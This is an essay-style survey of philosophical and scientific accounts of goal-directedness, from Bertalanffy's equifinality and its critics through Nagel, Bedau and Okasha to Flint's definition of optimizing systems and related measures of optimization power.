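In the mid-1960s the state of California paid aerospace companies to apply their methods to crime, waste, transport and the handling of information. The sociologist Ida Hoos studied this kind of work and criticised it in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). The methods had succeeded with missiles, where the customer states an objective and the engineers look for the cheapest way to reach it. In social policy, people disagree about the objective. Hoos argued that analysts hid this disagreement behind technical language, concentrated on what they could count and knew too little about the fields they were advising. For instance, a model that minimises the cost per tonne of burning rubbish leaves out the harm to people who live beside the incinerator unless someone puts a figure on it.

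Robert Lilienfeld, also a sociologist, criticized the theory itself in *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978). He thought it had produced little knowledge, so he looked to the position of its promoters to explain its popularity. If society is a system, experts on systems appear qualified to run it, and political conflicts look like faults for them to correct. Lilienfeld regarded systems theory as a world view that borrowed the prestige of science.

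Drack and Pouvreau write that Bertalanffy wanted general system theory to be more than a scientific theory, and that he faulted cybernetics for failing to provide a new philosophy of nature. In the opening chapter of his 1968 book, he cited the enthusiasm of politicians, including a Canadian premier who had written the "systems approach" into his platform, as a sign of the approach's reach. The theory was also marketed in cruder forms. In *Systems Theory*, Leighninger describes finding a brochure in his mailbox that presented it as a new way to understand oneself, be happy and succeed with other people.

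However, Bertalanffy shared much of the critics' alarm. In the same chapter he borrowed the phrase "new utopians" for the practitioners of systems engineering, and said they were already creating a new world, "brave or otherwise". In his foreword he warned that a systems science centred on computers and automation could become the ultimate technique for fitting people into what the historian Lewis Mumford called the megamachine. He also held that every whole involves competition between its parts, so he did not treat conflict as a fault. Hoos's criticism applies mainly to the consultants who sold systems analysis to governments. In 2024, Shalizi thought that such ventures should be separated from control engineering, the building of large information systems and philosophical writing like Bertalanffy's.

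Lilienfeld's argument also depends on the charge that the theory was empty, because its popularity among planners would need no special explanation if it had produced plenty of knowledge. Even if he was right about why people believed the theory, their motives do not make it false. Hoos's criticism is more useful for judging a particular plan, because one can check whether the analysts left something out.

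### Bertalanffy's political record

Von Bertalanffy answered the charge of vague analogy with a political example. He wrote that a theory treating the state as an organism would be the foundation for a totalitarian state, in which the individual counts for no more than a cell in a body or a worker in a beehive. Elsewhere in the book he insisted that a science of organisation must not become a manual for dictators. He had reason to know the danger, since he had once used similar language to support totalitarian ideas.

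Historians have reconstructed this part of his life from party and university records and from a large collection of his letters found in a second-hand bookshop in Buffalo in 2004. David Pouvreau's biography draws on both, and Goldstein's *A review of "The Dialectical Tragedy of the Concept of Wholeness"* summarises it. Before 1933 Bertalanffy had questioned the scientific basis of "racial hygiene", though he was also hostile to democracy, liberalism and socialism. He was in the United States when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and tried to stay there. After returning to Vienna that autumn, he applied to join the Nazi party. He wrote in his application that his work contributed to the scientific development of the National Socialist view of the world, and blamed earlier career setbacks on his sympathy for the movement.

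The short biography *Karl Ludwig von Bertalanffy* reports that the membership helped him secure his professorship at the University of Vienna, and the dean's recommendation had named it as a qualification. In an article for *Der Biologe*, a journal of Nazi biology, Bertalanffy called genuine scientific progress "a specific product of the Nordic spirit". Goldstein mentions similar hints in another article of the period, and a book in which Bertalanffy linked his theory of growth to anthropological ideas that others were using to support antisemitism. According to Pouvreau, these are the only racist remarks in his many publications. After the war, Bertalanffy denied the full extent of his involvement.

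Pouvreau concludes that Bertalanffy was an opportunist who used Nazi ideas to advance his career. This fits the record better than the view that he was a committed Nazi or a reluctant member, but it hardly excuses him. It also makes his later warnings harder to interpret. They may reflect a real change of mind, or they may have been convenient now that he was working in North America. Their argument is good either way, because citizens have interests of their own in a sense that cells do not.

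Bertalanffy was a Nazi party member when he published his 1940 theorem on equifinality, but its errors and merits are mathematical and do not depend on his character. Burton and Pütter had reached parts of the same theory before him. Politics did affect how he described the organism. He wrote that biologists had once thought of it as a republic of cells with equal rights, but that it was now seen as a hierarchy "dominated on each level by the Führer principle", the Nazi doctrine of absolute obedience to a leader. His theory allows for leading parts, in which small changes have large effects on the whole, but only as one possible arrangement. The sea-urchin embryo is a poor example of such an arrangement, since either of its first two cells can produce a whole larva without the other.

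## Whether equifinality is a mark of goal-directedness

Driesch thought a halved embryo must contain something that aims at the whole larva. Von Bertalanffy thought the physics of open systems made such an aim unnecessary, yet he included equifinality in a list of "types of finality", the ways something can seem directed at an end.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | An arrangement suits a purpose | Thorns that protect a plant from cattle |
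| Direction towards a final state | The process looks as if it depended on its end | Any system that settles into an unchanging state |
| Direction through structure | An arrangement of parts leads to a certain result | The governor of a steam engine |
| Equifinality | Different starts and routes lead to the same final state | An open system that attains a steady state |
| Purposiveness | Foresight of the goal guides present behaviour | Human planning |

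Von Bertalanffy accused the vitalists of using foresight to explain structure and equifinality. An embryo that foresaw the larva would need superhuman intelligence, and he saw no evidence of such intelligence.

Bertalanffy was right to separate equifinality from direction towards a final state, because a single run can show direction, while equifinality can only be seen by comparing runs that start differently. Every run of the sealed flask of A and B settles, so each looks directed, but flasks that start with 30 and 60 units settle in different states, so the system is not equifinal.

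Bertalanffy reserved equifinality for primary regulation, which "cannot be based upon predetermined structures or mechanisms". But a tank with a controller is also equifinal, and it depends on a predetermined mechanism. We therefore can't tell from a system's equifinality which kind of direction it has, if any.

### The final state in the formula

Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Such explanation has often seemed to require the future to act on the present. Bertalanffy admitted that he too had once defined finality as the reverse of causality, but he then argued that the puzzle comes from a way of writing equations.

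His example was growth in length. If *l* is an animal's length, *l*₀ its length at the start and *l*\* its final length, then

l = l\* − (l\* − l₀)e^(−kt).

The final length appears in the formula for every earlier moment, as if it drew the animal on. Differentiating gives

dl/dt = k(l\* − l),

so growth seems to depend on the distance still to go. But Bertalanffy had obtained the formula from

dl/dt = E − kl,

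where *E* stands for building up and *kl* for breaking down. This equation contains only present conditions. Like the apparent target of 20 litres in the tank without a controller, *l*\* is merely a ratio, *E*/*k*.

Suppose *E* is 10 centimetres a year and *k* is 0.2, which makes the final length 50 centimetres. A fish 10 centimetres long grows at 10 − 2 = 8 centimetres a year, which is also 0.2 × (50 − 10). Now suppose a food shortage next year will permanently halve *E*. The fish will end at 25 centimetres, but today it still grows at 8 centimetres a year. The *l*\* in the formula is the length the fish would reach if present rates continued, which may differ from the length it will reach.

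Bertalanffy treated the minimum principles of physics in the same way. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Louis Maupertuis took the principle of least action as proof of a purposeful creator. Bertalanffy replied that some quantity is at a maximum or minimum at equilibrium because rates of change are zero there. He argued that reaching this maximum or minimum looks like an aim only if physicists give the quantity a name such as "effort".

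The argument removes any need for causes in the future. It does not determine whether only some systems with ordinary causes have goals, because one can rewrite a thermostat's equations as easily as a bath's.

### Purpose as feedback from a goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour to distinguish what is goal-directed from what is not. The essay came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

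Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set three conditions for teleological behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, so that the object corrects its course according to how far it still is from the goal. A clock is active but has no final condition to reach. A target-seeking torpedo and a cat chasing a mouse meet all three conditions. The cat also predicts, since it runs to where the mouse will be.

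A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and a pendulum returning to rest both fail the first condition, because their energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed them. A thermostat with its heater and a pigeon flying home both pass.

The source of energy is a poor guide to purpose, however. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird only controls energy that remains outside it. An albatross gliding back to its nest would therefore not be behaving purposefully, while a pigeon flapping back to its loft would. The battery-powered circuit that settles at 4 volts is active, and its voltage returns faster the further it is from 4 volts. If that counts as correcting an error, a very simple circuit has a purpose; otherwise, the definition needs an account of what makes something a goal.

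### Matching the response to the situation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff offered a more exact condition, which he called directive correlation. Some earlier circumstance affects both the situation a system faces and the system's response. For each form the situation might take, only a matching response leads to the goal, and the system produces that response over a range of cases. The situation and the response must also be independent, meaning that any response could in principle occur in any situation.

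A pigeon released 50 kilometres north of its loft has to fly south to get home, and one released to the west has to fly east. The place of release affects both the direction of the loft and the direction the pigeon flies. The first pigeon could physically fly east, so the match between the two directions needs an explanation. If a heated house loses 2 kilowatts when it is 10 °C outside and 4 kilowatts when it is 0 °C, it stays at 20 °C only if the heater's output matches the loss. The heater could run at 2 kilowatts at either outside temperature, so this match needs an explanation too.

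The ball, by contrast, shows no directive correlation, because its position and the force on it cannot be mismatched. When it is 2 centimetres to the left of the centre, gravity and the slope push it to the right with one definite force. The pendulum shows none either, for the same reason.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a weaker criterion in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), plasticity, which is the attainment of a goal under a variety of circumstances. This is close to equifinality, but it covers different surroundings as well as different starting states, so it combines two of the kinds of robustness distinguished using the tanks with and without a controller. The pigeon and the thermostat meet this criterion, but so do the ball and the pendulum.

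### Nagel's conditions and Bedau's pendulums

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the best-known account of this type in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in two lectures in 1977. In his account, a goal-directed system must have plasticity, meaning that it can reach its goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It must also have persistence, meaning that within limits it adjusts to events that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His main example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. If the water content rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

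A ball in a bowl also meets both requirements, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel saw that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, which would make the term superfluous. Following Sommerhoff, he added that the controlling variables must be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others.

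| Account | Ball in a bowl | Damped pendulum | Thermostat and heater | Homing pigeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifinality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Directive correlation (Sommerhoff) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plasticity (Braithwaite) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plasticity and persistence (Nagel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with independent variables | No | No | Yes | Yes |

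Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each. If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because its swing is affected by gravity and by temperature, which changes the length of the band. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies, because both gravity and magnetism pull it back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude Nagel's own example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

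Another reading requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. That excludes pendulums, but it also excludes every system that succeeds in holding to a goal, because succeeding means matching the two. Nagel answered in 1977 that the forces must be independent except for the match that the system itself brings about. In a steam engine, a governor with spinning arms reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. With the governor disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the match comes from how the engine is built and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same holds for a marble in a bowl. Without the sides of the bowl, a push no longer meets a restoring force, so that match also depends on structure.

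The governor and the bowl still differ, because disconnecting the governor leaves a steam valve that an engineer can set to any opening, whereas slicing up the bowl destroys the restoring force. One could require that the part that detects an error be separable from the part that corrects it. This would exclude the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, but also certain ceramic heaters, whose electrical resistance rises so steeply at a particular temperature that they stay at a nearly constant temperature without a thermometer or a switch. Such a heater does much the same job as a thermostat and is equally equifinal. Separability depends on how a device works inside, which one cannot infer from its equifinality.

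Bedau concludes that equilibrium behaviour is goal-directed only if it has value, meaning that it is good for something. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl. The object moves exactly as any marble would, but its movement helps the creature stay upright. This condition separates the clear cases well. However, a moth that keeps returning to a lamp seems directed at the light even though it gains nothing from returning. A defender of the value account could answer that the moth's way of steering usually helps it, but then the value belongs to the mechanism in general and not to what the moth is doing now.

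One can also accept that goals are everywhere. Samengo ascribes a goal to any subsystem in which a broad set of initial states ends in a small set of final ones, so that its entropy falls, and adds that the observer chooses the subsystem's boundaries. A gas that Maxwell's demon drives into one chamber then "wants to shrink", provided the observer leaves out the demon. Oddly, hot coffee would also have a goal but iced coffee would not, although both reach the same state at room temperature. The hot coffee loses entropy as it cools, while the iced coffee gains entropy as it warms.

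Nagel was less sure of the distinction between goal-directed and other processes than his conditions suggest. In a passage that Suppes (2012) quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalled that scholars before Newton had thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. He called it an open question whether the present distinction always has an objective basis.

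### Goals that do not exist

The ball shows that equifinality is not sufficient for having a goal, and other cases show that it is not necessary. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. No signal from such an object can correct the searcher's course, and no search ends with finding it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming back to a native stream that has dried up. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) notes that impossible goals are a problem for Nagel in particular, because he required that a system be able to find the combination of variables that achieves the goal.

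A system can also reliably converge on a state that isn't its goal. When a new dam blocks a river, salmon arriving from many parts of the sea all end up in the pool below it. The pool is their common final state, but they would swim on if someone opened the dam. Similarly, a tank controller with a faulty gauge reliably brings the water to the wrong level.

One remedy is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances, such as if the dam were open. Okasha thinks this may help, but prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal. An animal might carry a record of its native stream, compare it with what it smells and change course accordingly. The record can remain after the stream is gone. Okasha stresses that such a representation need not be conscious.

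Defining goal-directedness as having an internal representation of the goal works better for salmon than for sea urchins. If a sea urchin's development is goal-directed in this sense, something in the embryo has to represent the larva, and the obvious candidate is the genome. Okasha considers the idea that the genome represents the larva more controversial than the claim that brains represent the world. If seemingly goal-directed systems turn out to share no inner feature, he thinks people may be projecting goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that humans tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and an embryo that recovers from being cut in half could easily prompt that reaction.

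### Persistence and plasticity by degrees

The biologist Daniel McShea asked how goal-directed systems are built instead of trying to define them. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argued that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos and even evolution share an organisation in which something moves within a larger structure that directs it. He later called this structure a field. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around a piece of food, and for a person groping for a light switch, it is the surface of the wall. The field returns the bacterium to its path after a disturbance and lets it find the path from many places. The theory does not require intention, as *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) points out.

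Lee and McShea then quantified persistence and plasticity. Persistence is how much more likely something is to move towards the goal than away from it, compared with chance. A bacterium that moves towards its food no more often than a random walker does has no persistence. Plasticity concerns how the length of the whole path grows with the distance from the start to the goal. If something heads straight for the goal, starting 10 millimetres further away adds 10 millimetres to its path. If the same change adds 12 millimetres to one bacterium's average path and 40 to another's, the first is more plastic.

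Equifinality alone does not show that a system is goal-directed, because random movement can also lead to the same end from every start. In one or two dimensions, with no barriers, a random walker eventually arrives. Somebody who wanders at random through an endless grid of streets and stops only on reaching home will get there from any corner, despite having no tendency to move in the right direction.

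Lee and McShea applied the measures to *Escherichia coli* swimming up a gradient of attractant and to a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees, varies with the circumstances, and has at least two components that seem partly independent. Measuring goal-directedness this way makes it possible to answer some questions that the older debate could not settle, such as whether one species seeks food more persistently than another.

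The measures do not solve the problem of the ball, and Lee and McShea do not claim that they do or set a score above which a system counts as goal-directed. A marble sliding through syrup to the bottom of a bowl would take an almost perfectly direct path from every side, and would outscore any bacterium. The researcher must also choose the goal before measuring, and salmon would score well if the chosen goal were the pool below the dam. In their present form, the measures apply only to goals that attract, so they do not cover an animal fleeing from a predator.

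Low scores also do not show that a goal is absent. Okasha observes that people often pursue a goal briefly, then change it or give up. A student who abandons an essay after an hour has shown little persistence but still had a goal during that hour.

### Actions that can be mistaken

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object that accounts based on persistence and plasticity leave out success and failure. A goal-directed action can come too early, too late, or when it should not happen at all. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury reliably exposes, rather than to the wound itself. This marker normally indicates damage, but the response to it can go wrong, and a clot that forms when it should not can block an artery. A useful clot and a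 harmful one may develop by the same steps into the same kind of plug, so the final state does not show which was a mistake.

A marble cannot make a mistake in this sense, even if a chip in the bowl stops it halfway down. Hill and colleagues judge an action's correctness by whether it is effective in its environment, for instance in feeding the organism or keeping it alive, and they do not require beliefs or desires. This standard suits organisms better than machines, because a torpedo that misses has failed only by the standards of the people who launched it.

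Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also tie goals to norms, which they derive from the way an organism maintains itself. They keep the idea of convergence but describe goals as transient attractors, which exist only for a time. A thirsty animal heads for the water hole from any direction, drinks and leaves. The water hole attracts it much as a steady state would, but only while the thirst lasts. Bertalanffy, however, defines equifinality by the values a system approaches as time goes to infinity. Since the animal eventually dies, those values would describe its remains rather than any goal it had.

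## Telling optimizing systems from passive relaxation

Many definitions of goal-directedness wrongly include the marble in its bowl, and Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. The AI researcher Alex Flint instead counts the marble as an optimizing system. His *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. This is close to equifinality, but the system may end in any of the target states. A ball in a valley with several hollows therefore qualifies, even if its starting point determines which hollow it reaches.

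Such a broad definition makes it harder to say how a thermostat or a tree differs from a system undergoing passive relaxation. In passive relaxation, a system settles towards rest or uniformity as existing differences even out, and nothing corrects its course.

### Flint's three measures

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping downhill on some function. The program holds an estimate *x* and keeps replacing it with

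x − 0.004x(x² − 2),

which lowers (*x*² − 2)² a little each time. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. The basin is smaller than Flint supposed, though. He counted every number the computer can store as a possible start. In fact any start above 0 and up to about 15.8 gives the right answer, but a start at −1 leads to −1.414, and a start at 100 sends the estimate to about −3,900 and then further away with every step.

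Flint grades optimizing systems by three measures. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust.

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any side, but a fence across the slope stops it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence, so the system with the robot is more robust. That system is also more dualistic, meaning that one part optimizes another. It is easier to retarget too, since flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. But the robot brings new weaknesses, because changing a single bit might stop it altogether. A tree can regrow after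 losing its branches, or even its trunk, yet no part of it optimizes the rest. Retargeting the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

Flint excludes a satellite from optimizing systems because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint also excludes a table of moving billiard balls, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. Readers replied that the billiard case depends on the target. If the target is any state in which the balls are at rest, friction brings them there from any starting state.

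### Builders in a sealed chamber

Von Bertalanffy tied convergence to openness, whereas Flint defines optimization for a "physically closed system" that contains both the optimizer and the thing it optimizes. In his example, builders live in a completely sealed chamber (an isolated system, in the terms used here) with food, a power source, materials and a blueprint for a house. They build the house, and if someone removes a wall overnight, they put it back.

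The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the builders are open systems inside the chamber. They eat, give off heat and deplete the stocks around them. Ten builders give off about 1,000 watts, which would warm 1,000 cubic metres of air by about 3 °C an hour if nothing else absorbed the heat. Melting ice could absorb it, but that would take about 260 kilograms a day, so an isolated chamber has to contain a heat sink as well as food.

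Flint accepts that the contents of the chamber would eventually decay into a uniform gas. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to a fixed time. The first remedy opens the system to energy again. The second drops the unlimited time in Bertalanffy's definition of equifinality.

### The metal bar

One reader objected that a metal bar also meets Flint's definition. Its temperature evens out from any starting pattern of hot and cold, and does so again if someone warms one end. By this reasoning, any isolated system that moves toward equilibrium is optimizing its entropy.

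An isolated bar fails Bertalanffy's test because its final temperature depends on its energy. A bar with one half at 80 °C and the other at 20 °C ends at 50 °C, but one with halves at 60 °C and 20 °C ends at 40 °C. An isolated bar does pass Flint's test, because "uniform temperature" is a set of states that includes both outcomes.

Flint distinguishes optimizing systems from passive relaxation by how small the target set is compared with the basin. He considers the universe as a whole, where nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum entropy. A system that runs down to equilibrium then ends in a target set almost as large as the basin it started from, so it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

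Whether this answer works depends on what counts as a state. In a rough model, the bar's heat comes in 100 units that hop at random between its left and right halves, and the bar counts as even if each half holds between 40 and 60 units.

| What a state specifies | Possible states | Share that count as even |
|---|---|---|
| The number of units on the left | 101 | 21% |
| The position of every unit | About 10³⁰ | 96% |

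With 10,000 units and limits of 45 and 55 per cent, the even states are a tenth of the possible numbers but practically all of the possible arrangements. The bar's target is therefore small if we measure temperatures but very large if we count microscopic arrangements.

The second way of counting also excludes too much. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, its energy spreads as heat through the ball and the ground. Heat can be distributed in vastly more ways than the ball can move, so most arrangements with that energy have the ball at the bottom. The same problem affects the sealed builders, because no isolated system can take a large set of microscopic states to a small one. Excluding the bar on these grounds would therefore exclude every isolated system that Flint wanted to include.

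Another reply is to count only the variables that someone cares about. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Setting it to 1 without knowing its present position releases at least one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Since nobody cares about the photon, the world has become more ordered relative to people's preferences. Under this reply, the builders still count as optimizing systems, but the bar counts again too for anyone who wants an even temperature, such as a cook with a frying pan.

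A measure of entropy that did not depend on such choices might settle the matter. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) study one in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that does not require choosing quantities such as temperature beforehand. Roughly, the entropy of a state is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its description, so a gas packed into one corner of a room has less entropy than one scattered throughout it.

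Daniel C (2025) applies this measure to optimization in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. An agent can narrow the states of one part of the world by releasing heat, by filling its memory as Maxwell's demon does, or by using information it already has about that part. As an example of the third, suppose a switch and a memory cell are either both 0 or both 1. The agent flips the switch if the cell holds 1. The switch ends at 0 in either case, and no entropy has to go elsewhere, because the cell still shows where the switch began.

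This accounting explains how convergence is possible, but it does not exclude passive cases such as a cooling cup of coffee. The observer still has to choose how finely to describe the world and which part of it to examine.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on this research problem, offers a third response. It accepts that systems with attractors are optimizers, though often boring ones, and looks for the interesting cases among agents. It adds that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet.

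### The same trouble on a grid

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to define Flint's measures precisely in the Game of Life, an artificial world made of a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The post calls a pattern robust for a target within a set of surroundings if the grid reaches the target whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in.

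| Physical example | Pattern in the Game of Life | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, which stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider, which travels and does not resume its course after a disturbance | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, which destroys gliders that run into it and is then alone on the board | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater, which would go looking for patterns to destroy (hypothetical) | Yes |

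Daniel Filan proposed the bottle cap as a challenge to definitions of optimization, since a cap keeps water within a small space. Flint excludes it because the water starts in the target set and stays there.

The post's first version also counted an empty board as an optimizing system, because stray live cells with too few neighbours die and leave the board empty again. The writers withdrew this claim when they noticed that any finite pattern recovers in the same way if the stray cells are far enough from it, so every finite pattern would qualify. The metal bar raises the same problem, because almost anything is an optimizing system if the target is undemanding enough.

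### Ten bits of narrowing

One might hope to measure optimization by how far a system narrows its possible states. Suppose an observer can distinguish temperatures a tenth of a degree apart. A cup of coffee that could start at any of 1,000 temperatures between 0 and 100 °C ends at one, 20.0 °C. The narrowing is

log₂(1,000/1) ≈ 10 bits.

Bertalanffy's tank can start at any of 1,000 levels, a tenth of a litre apart, and also ends at one, which is again a reduction of 10 bits. The tank whose controller adjusts the tap by integral feedback gives the same result, so the number of bits cannot be used to tell passive relaxation from control. The number also depends on the observer's instruments, since measuring ten times more finely adds 3.3 bits in every case.

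The measure improves if it includes lasting changes in the conditions. Suppose the drain can have any of four widths, with loss rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 per minute, giving 4,000 combinations of starting level and drain width. The tank with a fixed inflow of 10 litres a minute ends at 40, 20, 10 or 5 litres, depending on the drain, so its narrowing is still 10 bits. A controller with a large enough tap brings all 4,000 combinations to 20 litres, a narrowing of 12 bits.

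However, the score then depends on the choice of conditions. If the coffee cup can have any of four wall thicknesses, it too reaches one temperature from all 4,000 combinations, because the walls affect only how fast it cools. It therefore scores 12 bits even though it controls nothing.

### Improbable outcomes

Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely an equally good result would be without it. If *p* is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one in a preference ordering, the optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. If only one possible outcome in 1,000 ranks that high, the optimization power is about 10 bits. Flint puts more weight on whether the system still reaches the result after a disturbance than on how improbable the result is.

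The score depends on the default. If all 1,000 temperatures are equally likely by default, the cooled coffee scores 10 bits for someone who wants it at 20.0 °C. If the default is what happens when nobody interferes, it scores zero, because the coffee would have reached room temperature anyway. If the default is a cup that loses no heat, the score is 10 bits again, because the coffee would have stayed at whatever temperature it started at. We can credit the thermostat but not the cup only if we already regard the thermostat as an optimizer and heat loss as part of the background.

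Yudkowsky adds a condition that helps with simple cases, which is that talk of optimization is useful when someone can predict a narrow result but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always lands heads, it is enough to say so, without supposing that the coin wants to. The heat equation can be used to predict the metal bar's temperatures at every stage, even though its molecules move unpredictably, so there is no need to mention a goal. But an engineer who knows a thermostat's circuit can also describe the thermostat without mentioning a goal. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the condition concerns what an observer knows more than the physics of the system.

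A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer either. One reader pointed out that if every optimizer in some setting would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only about once in 1,000 tries.

### Obstacles and new targets

The robot in the valley can get past obstacles that would stop the ball, which fits most people's sense of optimization, but passive systems can also get around some obstacles. A stream flows around a boulder, and when it meets a ridge, it fills the hollow behind it and spills over. Heat in a metal bar flows around a hole. The reader who proposed the bar also noted that it is in one way more robust than an AI system, because removing a tiny piece can disable a computer but barely changes the bar.

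Counting the obstacles a system overcomes is therefore not enough to tell whether it is optimizing. A stream gets over a ridge only if there is lower ground beyond it and enough water to fill the hollow in front of it. It cannot pump itself uphill to reach a still lower valley. A robot moving a ball to a target can temporarily move the ball away from the target to get it there in the end. This ability distinguishes the robot from the stream, but requiring it of all optimizing systems would also exclude an ordinary thermostat, which only ever heats a room that is too cold.

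A later review of Flint's essay argues that agency requires learning as well as optimization, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards a result without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without the learning requirement, the review says, runaway global warming would count as the same kind of danger as a powerful AI system, although the two need different remedies.

Retargetability is more promising because it distinguishes a thermostat, which has a dial, from a valley, which does not, but it does not distinguish a thermostat from Bertalanffy's tank. It resembles Nagel's requirement that a system's controlling variables be independent. Turning the tank's tap slightly raises the inflow from 10 to 10.5 litres a minute, and the final level from 20 to 21 litres. If turning the tap is too large a change to count as microscopic, so is turning the dial. The difference is that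 the room stays at its new temperature when the weather changes, whereas the tank's level changes when the drain does.

Being easy to retarget can make a system less reliable. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives the example of a pattern that works as a computer. Changing its input gives it a new target, so any disturbance that alters the input will make it miss the original one.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures a related ability, called empowerment, and compares it with the energy it uses. Empowerment is the number of distinguishable future states that a system can reliably bring about, expressed in bits. A heater that can bring a room to any of 16 temperatures within an hour has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while a cooling cup has 0 bits because it has only one outcome. If the researcher uses the same resolution for both, empowerment distinguishes the heater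 from the cup, whereas counting how much their states narrow does not. But empowerment measures what a system could do, regardless of how well its controller uses that capacity, so the heater would still have 4 bits if a faulty thermostat switched it on and off at random.

### Free energy and selection

A ball at rest and a bar at an even temperature have no free energy left, whereas a working thermostat or a living tree needs a constant supply of it. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, accordingly defines a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. This definition excludes the marble in the bowl and explains why goal-directed systems are equifinal, but it does not exclude the tank or a flame. A flame fed by gas seeping from the ground recovers its shape after a gust and burns as long as the gas flows, but it has no mechanism for correcting errors.

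Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the restriction also excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells take continuous values and some patterns travel while keeping their shape. The researchers hid parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from them. Three of the four patterns tested tended to turn away from the hidden regions, and the fourth died on meeting them. After most smaller disturbances, the patterns recovered their shape but not necessarily their direction. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, and found large changes of direction only when a pattern recovered slowly and was badly distorted in the process.

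Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's definition does not apply to it. The computer that runs Lenia uses electricity, but it would keep using it if the pattern dissolved. Cool and colleagues suggest that the geometry of a system's basin of attraction might provide a measure of goal-directedness that works with or without energy, but they leave the question open.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also uses energy, defining intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Suppose two pumps each do 100 joules of useful work, but one pump's controller irreversibly processes a million bits and the other's processes ten million. By this definition, the first pump is ten times as intelligent. The measure can rank systems whose goals are already known, but it cannot show whether a system has a goal.

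Perhaps the difference is in how the system came to converge. *Evolution of Robustness to Noise and Mutation in Gene Expression Dynamics* (Kaneko, 2007) describes a simulation that evolved networks of 64 genes that could switch one another on or off. Each run began with all the genes off, and random noise disturbed them during the run. A network's fitness depended on whether eight particular genes were on at the end. In every generation, Kaneko kept the fittest quarter of 300 networks and made slightly altered copies of them.

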